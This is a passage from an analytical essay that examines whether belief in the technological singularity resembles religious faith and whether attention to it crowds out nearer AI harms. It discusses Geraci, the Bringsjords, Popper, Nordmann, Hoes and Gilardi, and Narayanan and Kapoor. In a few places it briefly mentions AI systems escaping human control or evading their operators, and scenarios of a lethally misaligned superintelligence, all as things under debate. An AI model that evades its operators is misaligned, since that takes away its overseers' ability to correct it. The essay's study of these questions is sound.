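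Doctorow's explanation fits a singularity after which everything is possible. He attributed that version to Vinge and described it as the stage when people upload their minds and run many copies of themselves. But none of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence required uploading. An intelligence explosion that stopped at some physical limit would also leave many problems unsolved, so it would not be the end of progress.

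The Australian writer Damien Broderick replied in the comments under Doctorow's essay that he had answered the joke ten years earlier, when he wrote that the singularity was a metaphor taken from an exponential graph and that nobody expected Jesus Christ to be there. In the same passage, though, he said that some of the dead might be revived if their heads had been frozen, and that the living might enter "a remarkable new kingdom". He was right that the prediction did not come from scripture, but he had conceded much of the resemblance in content.

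### Apocalyptic books about robots

*Apocalyptic AI* (2008), by the religion scholar Robert Geraci, provides the most detailed comparison of texts. It identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: the writers feel alienated from the present world, long for a new heavenly one, and expect to live there in purified bodies.

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, finds the same pattern in four books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. In these books, people are alienated by having bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of personal death. The new world is cyberspace, and the new body is software. Both men expect to resurrect the dead by simulating them in enough detail, and argue that the copy would be as good as the original because a person is a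 pattern. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds much the same hope in more recent talk about AI, that technology will mend a broken world, extend the body's life and free the mind from matter.

This is strong evidence about content, because raising the dead is far more specific than a hope that things will get better. But it applies only to particular authors. Geraci acknowledges that the engineer Kevin Warwick expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. David Chalmers points out in *The Singularity*, his reply to critics, that very few of the theological works and science fiction stories his commentators offered as forerunners involve machines that keep building better machines. The comparison with religion therefore fits promises of digital immortality much better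 than it fits the intelligence explosion.

The comparison between singularity advocacy and religious faith is incomplete even where it applies. Geraci and Robinson recall that the theologian Noreen Herzfeld thought advocates of a posthuman future were at odds with most Christian promises of transcendence. Other religious people see no conflict. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agrees with another writer that the singularity is not a religion but is compatible with religious views.

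Geraci also claims that widespread Jewish and Christian ideas about the apocalypse produced these hopes for machines. He compares the West with Japan, where, in Shinto, both natural and manufactured things have sacred power. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Popular books about robots in Japan do not promise an escape from the body. The contrast is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that religion made the difference.

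Geraci observes that Stross and Doctorow look for ways uploading and superhuman machines could go wrong. Stross wrote about selfish machines that use uploaded minds as currency, and Doctorow built a murder mystery around uploading. Geraci argues that such books still help spread the promises of these technologies by making them familiar. He gives no survey of readers to support this, but Stross received mail from people who took him for a zealot, which suggests that some of them had missed the irony.

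### Whether a copy of you would be you

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined the promise of immortality itself. In outline, her argument against it runs:

1. People who expect to survive as software expect to be the same person as the program.
2. A program can run in two places at once, and each copy would have an equal claim to be the original person.
3. If both copies were that person, they would be identical with each other.
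4. But they are two separate programs, which may go on to lead different lives.
5. So neither of them is the original person, and a single copy is no better placed just because nobody made a second.

An advocate can answer that survival doesn't require strict identity, and that a successor with all your memories is about as good. Many people would find that a poor substitute if they had to die in the process. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen replied that philosophers demand too much precision from the vague idea of identity, since each of us changes enormously between the ages of five and fifty. He thought continuity matters instead, and that a person might keep it if engineers replaced their parts gradually.

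Proudfoot also suggested a motive for the belief. According to terror management theory in psychology, people adopt beliefs that help them cope with knowing they will die. That could explain why somebody accepts a weak argument for uploading, but not why somebody expects an intelligence explosion to kill everyone, which offers little comfort. Proudfoot added that none of this proves the singularity hypothesis false.

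### The argument that believers are fideists

Fideism is the view that people should believe certain things without evidence, or even against it. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argued that believers in the singularity are fideists, and expanded the argument in 2012 with Paul Bello. It runs:

1. The singularity is "weighty and unseen", since it would matter enormously and nobody has observed it.
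2. A person can base a belief in such a thing on deductive argument or on direct perception, and otherwise she is a fideist.
3. The deductive arguments for the singularity fail.
4. Nobody has perceived a singularity, and what we do perceive counts against one.
5. So people who believe in it are fideists.
6. Fideism may be acceptable in religion, but it is not acceptable in science and engineering.

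The second premise is the weakest because it leaves out most reasoning about the future. Nobody considers seismologists fideists for expecting a large earthquake in California at some point, although they can't deduce it from first principles and haven't seen it. They infer it from the movement of the ground and the record of past earthquakes.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord could answer that their framework includes moderate rationalism, which requires a good argument but not a proof. But then the third premise has to mean that the arguments for the singularity are bad, not merely inconclusive. Part of the 2012 case was that Chalmers's first premise is uncertain, because human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer. But someone who gives that premise a probability of 0.8 has already allowed for that uncertainty.

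In a commentary on Chalmers, Selmer Bringsjord also argued that ordinary computers could never create machines of a more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity* that they wouldn't need to. Mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so intelligence could increase enormously within it.

The fourth premise looks weaker now than it did in 2011, when the Bringsjords' example was that a sharp toddler easily outdid any machine that tried to use natural language. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. If the failure of machines to talk was evidence against the singularity, their success must be evidence for it, though perhaps not much, because a machine can talk well without being able to design a better machine.

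In his published reply to the 2012 version, Vernor Vinge agreed that nobody can prove the singularity will happen, but said that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. He suggested that planners consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. He thought some of the people involved might be slightly fideistic and that this was fine, because entrepreneurs without any such faith would produce fewer failures but also fewer inventions. That is a good defence of an inventor who risks her own savings, but it doesn't help a futurist whose client is paying for an estimate.

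The argument also conflates believing without evidence with believing on poor evidence. Kurzweil may be wrong about what his plot of computing speeds shows, but he is appealing to evidence, and a critic can show him a better plot, which would not matter to a true fideist. Whether the futurist with a credence of 0.9 is a fideist depends on how she responds when somebody points out that her argument can't support that number.

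### Prophecy and prediction

Karl Popper gave critics another way to make the charge. He distinguished a prophecy, which tells people that something is coming, from a technological prediction, which tells them what to do if they want a certain result. A forecaster prophesies when he announces a typhoon, whereas an engineer makes a technological prediction when she says how to build a shelter that will survive one. Popper had no objection to forecasting typhoons. He objected to people who made similar forecasts about history:

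1. Scientific predictions are normally conditional, and say what will happen if certain conditions hold.
2. Scientists can make unconditional predictions far ahead only about systems that are isolated and repeat themselves, such as the planets.
3. Human history is neither isolated nor repetitive.
4. So nobody can make scientific, unconditional predictions about its distant future.

The argument applies to anyone who calls the singularity inevitable. According to Geraci, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis has suggested that the rise of supremely intelligent machines may be built into the laws of physics, and Kurzweil treats exponential growth as a law that human culture must obey. Popper would have agreed with Horner that Kurzweil has mistaken a trend for a law. The objection does not apply to Chalmers's version, which the words "absent defeaters" make conditional, or to a futurist who gives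 a probability.

*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* uses Popper's critique of historicism to place speculation about the singularity on the border between technological prediction and prophecy. People would have to build the machines, so part of the claim is about engineering. But the singularity is also supposed to reveal the permanent limits of human reason, which engineers can't test by building anything. Anyone who defines the singularity as the point beyond which we can't foresee life also has no basis for promising that it will be paradise.

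Popper thought prophecy was tempting for social reasons as well. In a 1945 passage that Perone quotes on his weblog, Popper wrote that it is flattering to belong to an inner circle that can predict history. He added that prophets run little risk of exposure, because they can always retreat to less sweeping predictions. Kurzweil made such a retreat when he said his book had named decades, not years.

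### From believers to activists

Mark Potts, writing as Mark Plus, originally defined a "singularitarian" in 1991 as a person who believes the concept of a singularity. The word later came to mean someone who acts to bring the singularity about. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Eliezer Yudkowsky described singularitarians as people who consider the singularity possible, beneficial and not mystical, and who work towards it. Kurzweil's looser definition of 2005 covers anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

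An activist for the singularity, unlike someone who only expects it, has given up time or money for the idea and would find it hard to change her mind, so she has a motive to ignore evidence against it. But she may also know more about the subject than anyone else. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and at first wanted to hasten the event. Within months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of making it safe. He still expected superhuman machines, but he had changed his mind in response to an argument on the question that mattered most to his new institute.

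In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) makes the harshest version of the charge that extreme futurists form a movement. He argues that they have translated the attributes of God into technical terms. Omniscience becomes superintelligence, omnipotence becomes bodies with vastly greater powers and lifespans, and perfect benevolence becomes unlimited wealth for everybody. He adds that they often belong to membership organizations led by gurus whom few outsiders take seriously.

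The translation is neat but looser than Geraci's parallels, because a machine that exceeds every human chemist is not omniscient, and cheap energy isn't a form of love. Carrico is right that there are organizations. Geraci names several, including the World Transhumanist Association and the Order of Cosmic Engineers, and says that Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky helped direct groups of this kind. The anthropologist Beth Singler describes communities that deride religion and aim to perfect human rationality, yet still return to religious stories. But political parties and birdwatching societies also have members and admired leaders. A critic would have to show that a group punishes doubt to establish that it resembles a church in a way that should worry outsiders.

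There is at least one example to the contrary, since Ramez Naam publicly doubted the enthusiasts' dates while teaching at Singularity University.

### Whether the resemblance matters

Naam's doubts featured in a 2014 exchange that shows how easily the different charges get mixed up. The journalist Erik Sofge, in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, called the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative". He noted that Vinge had cited a Greg Bear short story when describing a sudden take-off, like a prophet quoting scripture. He also said that novelists tend to skip the hard part of explaining how a machine becomes self-aware. Vinge's own novella *True Names* takes only a few paragraphs to explain how a security program does so by accident over many years. Sofge also listed failed predictions by famous researchers. Herbert Simon said in 1965 that within twenty years machines would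 be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1970 Minsky expected human-level AI in three to eight years.

The failed predictions are Sofge's best evidence because they are a reason to distrust new dates, but they don't show that the people proposing those dates rely on faith. Sofge also argued that almost every path to superhuman machines requires an understanding of the human brain, which nobody has. AI companies have since made rapid progress by training large networks on text, although neuroscientists still can't explain how people think.

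George Dvorsky, a Canadian futurist, was annoyed enough to arrange a debate with Naam. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, they agreed on more than either seems to have expected. Dvorsky argued that powerful specialized systems could escape human control even if they weren't conscious and nobody had copied the brain. This was a good answer to Sofge, but Dvorsky also argued that speculative fiction has predictive power, which was a poor answer because stories are not forecasts.

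Naam thought the word "singularity" did harm because it had acquired a "quasi-religious" aura and people invoked it as the answer to illness, climate change and poverty. He preferred more specific terms, and Dvorsky agreed to retire the word. But Dvorsky also said that the machines he feared might come in decades or in centuries, and that it was unproductive to get bogged down in timelines. A claim with no date can't embarrass its author the way Simon's and Minsky's predictions did, because no amount of waiting can disprove it.

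Even if the critics are entirely right about the content, it doesn't follow that the singularity won't happen. For thousands of years people told stories about gods and angels who could fly. Those stories were no guide to whether the Wright brothers' aeroplane would leave the ground, and somebody had to examine its wings and engine to find out.

The resemblance does affect how much we should trust enthusiasts who offer no argument. Suppose a person would be convinced of the singularity with probability 0.9 if it were really coming, and with probability 0.85 if it were not, because she so badly wants to live for ever. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.1 in the singularity and learns only that she is convinced should raise it to about 0.105, so her conviction is almost worthless as evidence. But if she also gives a good argument, it is as strong as it would be from anyone else.

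### Signs to look for

Advocacy of the singularity resembles religious faith when advocates shield the claim from evidence and treat agreement as a matter of loyalty or hope. This shows in their behaviour over time, and sceptics can behave in much the same way.

| Sign | In an advocate | In a sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence would matter | Names no result that would lower confidence | Names no result that would raise it |
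| The claim moves | Postpones the date without comment | Changes the definition of intelligence after a machine meets it |
| Doubt becomes disloyalty | Treats doubters as enemies of progress | Treats anyone who is interested as a cultist |

A forecaster who moves a date and explains her mistake, as in "I expected this by 2020, and I was wrong about the cost of chips," is doing what she should. A bet is one of the better signs of good faith, because each side names a result that would prove it wrong. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which it has to be mistaken for a human in conversation. The Bringsjords and Bello did something similar by proposing a milestone, a machine that could write a program from a mathematical description of a simple function. Vinge answered in 2012 that this sounded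 achievable already, and complained that people tend to call a milestone trivial once a machine has passed it.

Sam Altman is a suitable advocate to test because he has said that the singularity has begun. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the take-off had started. He expected systems that could work out new insights in 2026 and thought that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. People can check these predictions against their dates, which counts in his favour, and the essay did not attack doubters. His July 2026 announcement is much harder to test, because on a curve with no tipping point, no particular event has to happen for him to be right. He has not postponed the singularity, but he now uses the word in a sense that requires less to happen than Vinge's did.

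The AI researcher Yann LeCun is as dismissive of such claims as anyone in the field, though he believes that human-level machines are possible. He said on the Big Technology podcast in March 2025 that there was no way that scaling up language models would produce human-level AI, and that it would not happen within two years. His prediction therefore has a deadline too, March 2027. He teased colleagues who disagreed but did not accuse them of disloyalty. "No way" is a very strong claim, but he too could avoid conceding that he was wrong. Companies now combine language models with other kinds of training and with software tools. If one of those systems reached the human level, he could say that its makers had done more than scale up a language model.

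Judging by these few statements, neither man is a clear case of faith. Both gave dates that could prove them wrong, but both could avoid admitting error by arguing over what a word means. A futurist who quotes either man to a client should therefore ask what outcome that man would accept as proof he was wrong, and write down the answer before the predicted date.

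## Whether attention to the singularity crowds out nearer problems

A futurist can state her credence honestly, show none of the signs of faith-like advocacy, and still be told that she is working on the wrong subject. Every hour she spends on machines that redesign themselves is an hour she doesn't spend on poverty, climate change, war or the harm that existing technology already does. Set out in full, the complaint runs:

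1. Attention is limited, whether we count it in working hours, money, newspaper space or parliamentary time.
2. Talk of the singularity takes a share of it.
3. That share would otherwise have gone to nearer concerns.
4. Nearer concerns lose more from this than anybody gains from the talk.
5. So people should talk about the singularity less.

A person has limited attention in any one week, but it is less clear that a whole society does, because an alarming subject can attract donors and students who would otherwise have contributed nothing to nearer problems.

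Nobody has a good measure of how much attention goes to the singularity rather than to nearer problems. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, repeats another philosopher's observation that Google Scholar finds far more work on "human enhancement" than on "poverty ethics" or "preventable disease ethics". But people who study poverty rarely call their subject poverty ethics, so the search misses most of their work. *WHO and artificial intelligence* claims that academic and public debate mostly reproduces "strong" narratives about AI, including the singularity. But its definition of a strong narrative covers any description of AI as a powerful force whose harms need urgent action, which would include the views of many campaigners against present harms.

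Stories about superintelligence probably get more attention than their likelihood alone justifies. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one scholar pointed out that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence very easy to talk about, which doesn't show that it is the greatest risk.

The complaint depends most on where the attention would otherwise have gone. Somebody who reads an article about the singularity on the train might have read about football instead. Rueda also separates two kinds of neglect that critics tend to conflate: neglect of the same technology's present problems and neglect of unrelated problems. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first kind, so there is little evidence on whether interest in the singularity draws attention away from unrelated problems such as malaria.

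### Nordmann's "if and then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) made the most careful version of this complaint, in a dispute about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. He objected to sentences that begin with a possible technology and end with a demand for immediate attention. One of his examples is that if engineers could connect brains to machines, the research threatens our privacy, because the machines might read our minds. Within one sentence, a device that is only a possibility becomes a threat that somebody must deal with now, though nobody has given a reason to expect it.

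His example about ageing shows how the same move can create a duty. If we could abolish ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Without the "if", the argument makes anyone who doubts that the research will succeed an accomplice to murder.

Nordmann thought that exponential curves, including Kurzweil's, make the "if" easy to forget. He quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients had managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and about 40, or five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 at a similar rate of progress. That depends heavily on what "similar" means. Patients would have reached the speed of normal speech, very roughly 750 letters a minute, around 2013 if their speed had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, but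 would have managed only 22 letters a minute in 2020 if it had kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year.

In 2023 a team at Stanford reported an implant that turned a patient's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of normal speech. The extrapolation was too optimistic but far from ridiculous. Nordmann could still say that he doubted machines that read thoughts, and that this implant decodes signals for moving the mouth.

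He considered ethical concern a scarce resource and thought that deep-brain stimulation, among other things, was getting too little of it. Doctors were already using this treatment, in which implanted electrodes can relieve tremors or severe depression when switched on, and it raised the question of who controls a patient's mood. He contrasted speculation about enhancement with the debate on global warming, in which people satisfied themselves that the trend was real before looking for ways to stop it.

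The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that concern about speculation was a distraction. If ethicists avoided speculative cases, she argued, scientists would have no ethical guidance while they were still choosing what to build, and some of the most important ethical projects would never start. She thought people should put their effort where it does the most good, which is not necessarily on the most current or most likely problems. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, a very unlikely event is worth preparing for if it would be bad enough.

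Roache is right that being current is a poor test of a problem's importance. But her rule requires an estimate of how likely the event is, and Nordmann complained that people skip that estimate. Someone who starts out thinking the event is possible and ends up assuming it will happen will put far too much effort into preparing for it, while believing that she is following Roache's advice. Nordmann went too far, though, when he criticized Nick Bostrom for writing in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could prove false. He took Bostrom to be treating an uncertain event as if it were as likely as not. Bostrom concluded that we should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050, which requires only that its probability not be negligible. Twenty years later, ruling it out looks like an even bigger assumption.

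Nordmann did not object to imagining such futures. He wrote that science fiction scenarios can raise good philosophical questions because people suspend disbelief and stop asking what is likely to happen. He compared them to Descartes's evil demon, which philosophers take seriously enough to learn from without believing in it. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* adds that thinking about a remote technology can supply research questions and concepts that people will need if it arrives.

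### What happens when people read about catastrophe

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people care less about present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

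In each study, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

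Headlines warning of catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table gives their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The p-value is roughly the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted p-value accounts for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true.

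| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after reading warnings | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
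| Significance if they happen | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Significance if they happen | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the second study, which is what critics of singularity talk would predict. After adjustment, it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger third study. The published figures imply that the third study's result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the second study's. The unweighted average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which would be too small to worry about.

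The experiments are good evidence that reading about catastrophe doesn't make people dismiss bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about crowding out, because the control group read nothing. If a newspaper has room for only five stories and all five are about extinction, it has no room for one about bias. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about bias. Participants could also rate every problem nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. Hoes told the University of Zurich's news service only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which fairly describes the result.

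The study also included a question about the importance of other social issues, but the published article does not report the results. It therefore does not show whether people who read about runaway machines care less about poverty or the climate.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They say concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of catastrophe probably doesn't distract the public from nearer problems, because the public hardly responds to it, though it may still waste the time of the people who produce it.

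### Budgets, laws and careers

We have to look at the decisions that governments, foundations and graduates make, which a survey can't show. The year 2023 is something like a natural test, because warnings of human extinction from AI became front-page news that spring.

Policymakers kept addressing nearer harms. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and it stood until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 better supports the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that other national and international bodies were already handling present harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House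 of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation, though a committee added that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

Funding for groups that work on present harms seems to have grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations said they would spend more than $200 million on AI's effects on the public. But foundations take months to approve a grant, and all AI causes were growing at the time, so these groups might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should generally assume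 claims of distraction are false. The grants and the executive order are consistent with that, but only for worries about the same technology.

The complaint is more plausible for careers. A mathematician who takes a job modelling an intelligence explosion cannot spend the same years modelling epidemics. A proper test would follow people who nearly took such a job and see what they did instead. If most of them went into finance, these jobs draw few people away from work on poverty and climate change.

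### Imminent ends and short horizons

Talk of the singularity might do harm by changing how believers behave, even if it takes up no one's time. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argues this in *An Apocalypse of Self-Abdication*, part of his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*. Someone who thinks the Rapture is imminent may see little point in fixing the problems of this life, and may even welcome wars that seem to bring it closer. Similarly, he suggests, someone who expects the singularity soon may stop designing technology to serve people. He thinks sane believers differ from fanatics in how well they keep track of timing.

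Lanier grew up around images of the Rapture in rural New Mexico and knows the technologists he criticizes, but he offers little evidence about their behaviour. His concrete example is a version of Microsoft Word that automatically treated text as the start of an outline. He blames the feature on a belief that computers are coming to understand people better than people understand themselves, but its designers may have misjudged what users would find helpful. Expecting an early singularity can also draw people's attention to present problems, because someone who fears losing control of machines within ten years has a strong reason to care about this year's safety rules.

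His argument concerns people who believe that the event is close, so it doesn't apply to a futurist with a credence of 0.02. A claim by Stewart Brand, who founded the Whole Earth Catalog, might apply. In his 1999 essay *The Singularity*, he wrote that "the mere prospect of a technological Singularity changes behavior", whether or not one occurs. People were already speaking of the near future in months and the distant future in years. If everything beyond a few decades is unknowable, people start to see haste as a virtue.

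The prospect of a singularity gives people a reason to hurry only if one is fairly likely to arrive before their current plans pay off. Suppose a forester plants oaks that will pay off in 50 years, and a singularity would make them worthless. If she thinks a singularity has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, the probability that the oaks will pay off is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 0.08, and she should plant something that grows faster. If she instead thinks the probability of one by 2100 is 0.3, with the risk constant from year to year, the oaks have a 0.79 chance of paying off, and she has little reason to change her plans.

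So the evidence doesn't permit enough confidence in a singularity to justify the short horizons Brand described. People may shorten their horizons anyway, because a vivid prospect can affect them more than its probability warrants. But Brand was writing at the height of the dot-com boom, when investors had plenty of other reasons to hurry, and he offered no measurements that would separate the causes. He called the singularity frightening and assumed that humanity would somehow dodge it, but he still wanted people to warn about it early and build in correctives.

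### Dividing 100 hours

Whether attention to the singularity takes more from nearer concerns than it gives back depends on how likely each problem is to be real and how much is at stake. In a simple model, a futurist divides 100 hours between nearer concerns and the singularity. Each further hour on a subject achieves less than the one before, so let the benefit of h hours be w × ln h, where ln is the natural logarithm and w is the probability that the problem is real multiplied by what is at stake.

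The hour after the first h is then worth about w/h. If that figure were higher for one subject, she could do better by moving time to it, so at the best division the two figures are equal:

w₁/h₁ = w₂/h₂, and therefore h₂ = 100 × w₂/(w₁ + w₂).

Each subject gets hours in proportion to its weight, which is its probability multiplied by its stakes. If nearer concerns have a probability of 0.9 and stakes of 1, their weight is 0.9.

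| Probability of singularity | Stakes | Weight | Hours on singularity | Hours on nearer concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 53 | 47 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 92 | 8 |

The probability is the same in the last two rows, and nobody has learned anything new about machines. The futurist reallocates 82 hours only because they have decided that a singularity would matter 1,000 times as much as nearer concerns, rather than 10 times. People can argue about evidence for a probability, but there is hardly any evidence for choosing between 10 and 1,000 as the figure for stakes. That figure could be in the billions if human extinction counts as the loss of every future generation.

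Averaging doesn't solve her problem, because she could do it in two ways that give different answers. If she thinks stakes of 10 and 1,000 are equally plausible, she can average them to get 505, and the model then assigns the singularity 85 hours. If she instead averages the hours the model assigns under each estimate, the singularity gets 51. The first method maximizes expected benefit, while the second gives each estimate equal influence over the hours. She would need a reason to prefer one method, and nothing in the model provides it.

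It also leaves out how much an hour of work helps, and Chalmers conceded that thinking about the singularity might not help at all. People know so little about what machines that don't yet exist will be like that an hour of work on the singularity might be only a hundredth as effective as an hour on nearer concerns. In that case, the weight of 10 in the bottom row falls to 0.1, and the 92 hours fall to 10. Defenders of long-term work often describe the stakes in detail but say much less about how effective the work would be.

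How much time a futurist should spend on the singularity also depends on how much other futurists spend on it. Suppose 100 futurists have 100 hours each, and the right share for the singularity is 10 per cent of the total, or 1,000 hours. If 99 of them spend only 500 hours on it between them, the last one should spend all her hours on it, but if they already spend 2,000, she should spend none. Critics who say that the subject gets too much attention may be right about the profession and wrong about a futurist whose colleagues all ignore it.

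A sensible futurist would take the table as a reason to be cautious about her inputs. She could start with ten hours, use some of them to find out whether further work would help anyone, and ask how high the stakes would have to be before she changed the split. If her answer depends entirely on a number she made up, she should tell her client.

### Ignoring a danger because it sounds absurd

The opposite mistake is to ignore a real danger because it sounds silly. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) accuses the journal Nature of making this mistake in a June 2023 editorial, which urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price answers with a rule from risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

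He illustrates the rule with the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold would damage the rubber seals. A NASA official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, the shuttle launched, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman it was nearer 1 in 100.

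Price suggests 1 in 10 million as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a danger to the whole species, which is roughly the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights. The airline figure is per flight, but he doesn't say what period his limit for AI covers. Even on a generous reading, the risk from the singularity is well above that limit. A futurist who gives an intelligence explosion a probability of 0.02, and thinks one explosion in a hundred would end in disaster, puts the risk at 1 in 5,000.

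We can use Price's rule to decide which dangers we may not ignore, but not how much attention each should get, and pandemics and nuclear war also meet its standard. The harm from a false alarm differs too. The engineers wanted NASA to wait for warmer weather, whereas stopping AI research might delay medicines that would save many lives. Price's argument therefore succeeds against Nature's demand that people stop talking, but it doesn't support any particular division of the 100 hours. He doesn't claim that it does, and he wants the same community to work on near and distant risks together.

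In *From Nano to Quantum*, Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) look back at nanotechnology and warn mainly against a "novelty trap", in which ethicists treat every new technology as if it raised unprecedented questions. They also acknowledge a "nothing-new trap", in which people dismiss a real change as an old worry. Someone who has heard forty years of failed predictions about AI could easily fall into the second trap.

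### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered the most influential recent case for attending to ordinary problems in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and courts have to change their rules and habits. They therefore expect the economic transformation to take decades, with people remaining in control.

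Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that preparing for a singularity can make nearer problems worse, even if it takes no time away from them. Policymakers who expect a superintelligence may try to keep powerful models in a few trusted hands. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They would prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences so that society can absorb attacks and accidents whoever has the models.

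In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examines two of that year's best-known warnings, the scenario *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that both depend on the same steps, from an intelligence explosion to a superintelligence whose aims are lethally different from ours, and he disputes every step. If he is right, time spent preparing for that outcome is largely wasted. But his argument is about how likely the outcome is, and many disagreements about distraction are really disagreements about probability. Someone who puts the probability of an intelligence explosion at 0.3 will not agree with someone who puts it at 0.001 on what counts as a distraction.

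The obvious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an intelligence explosion could begin before hospitals adopt AI. If AI speeds up AI research, the first effects appear inside a few companies that adopt their own products at once. The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, made a similar argument in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in July 2025. The reply identifies a serious gap in the argument from slow adoption, and companies' growing use of AI in their own research makes it harder to dismiss. It doesn't refute the whole essay, because the bottlenecks Thorstad described would still delay the wider effects.

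In November 2025, members of the two camps published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until machines can do nearly everything people can, and that if such machines arrived soon, they would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that governments should be able to track what AI companies are doing, that outside audits are useful, and that AI should not yet control critical systems.

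An hour spent on any of those measures serves both subjects, though the table assumed that each hour serves only one. An auditor checking how a model behaves may find a biased hiring tool or a system that evades its operators. Other measures force a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful models to be widely available so that defenders can use them, while people who fear an intelligence explosion often want to restrict them, and a government can't do both with the same model.

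## The singularity as one scenario among several in futures work

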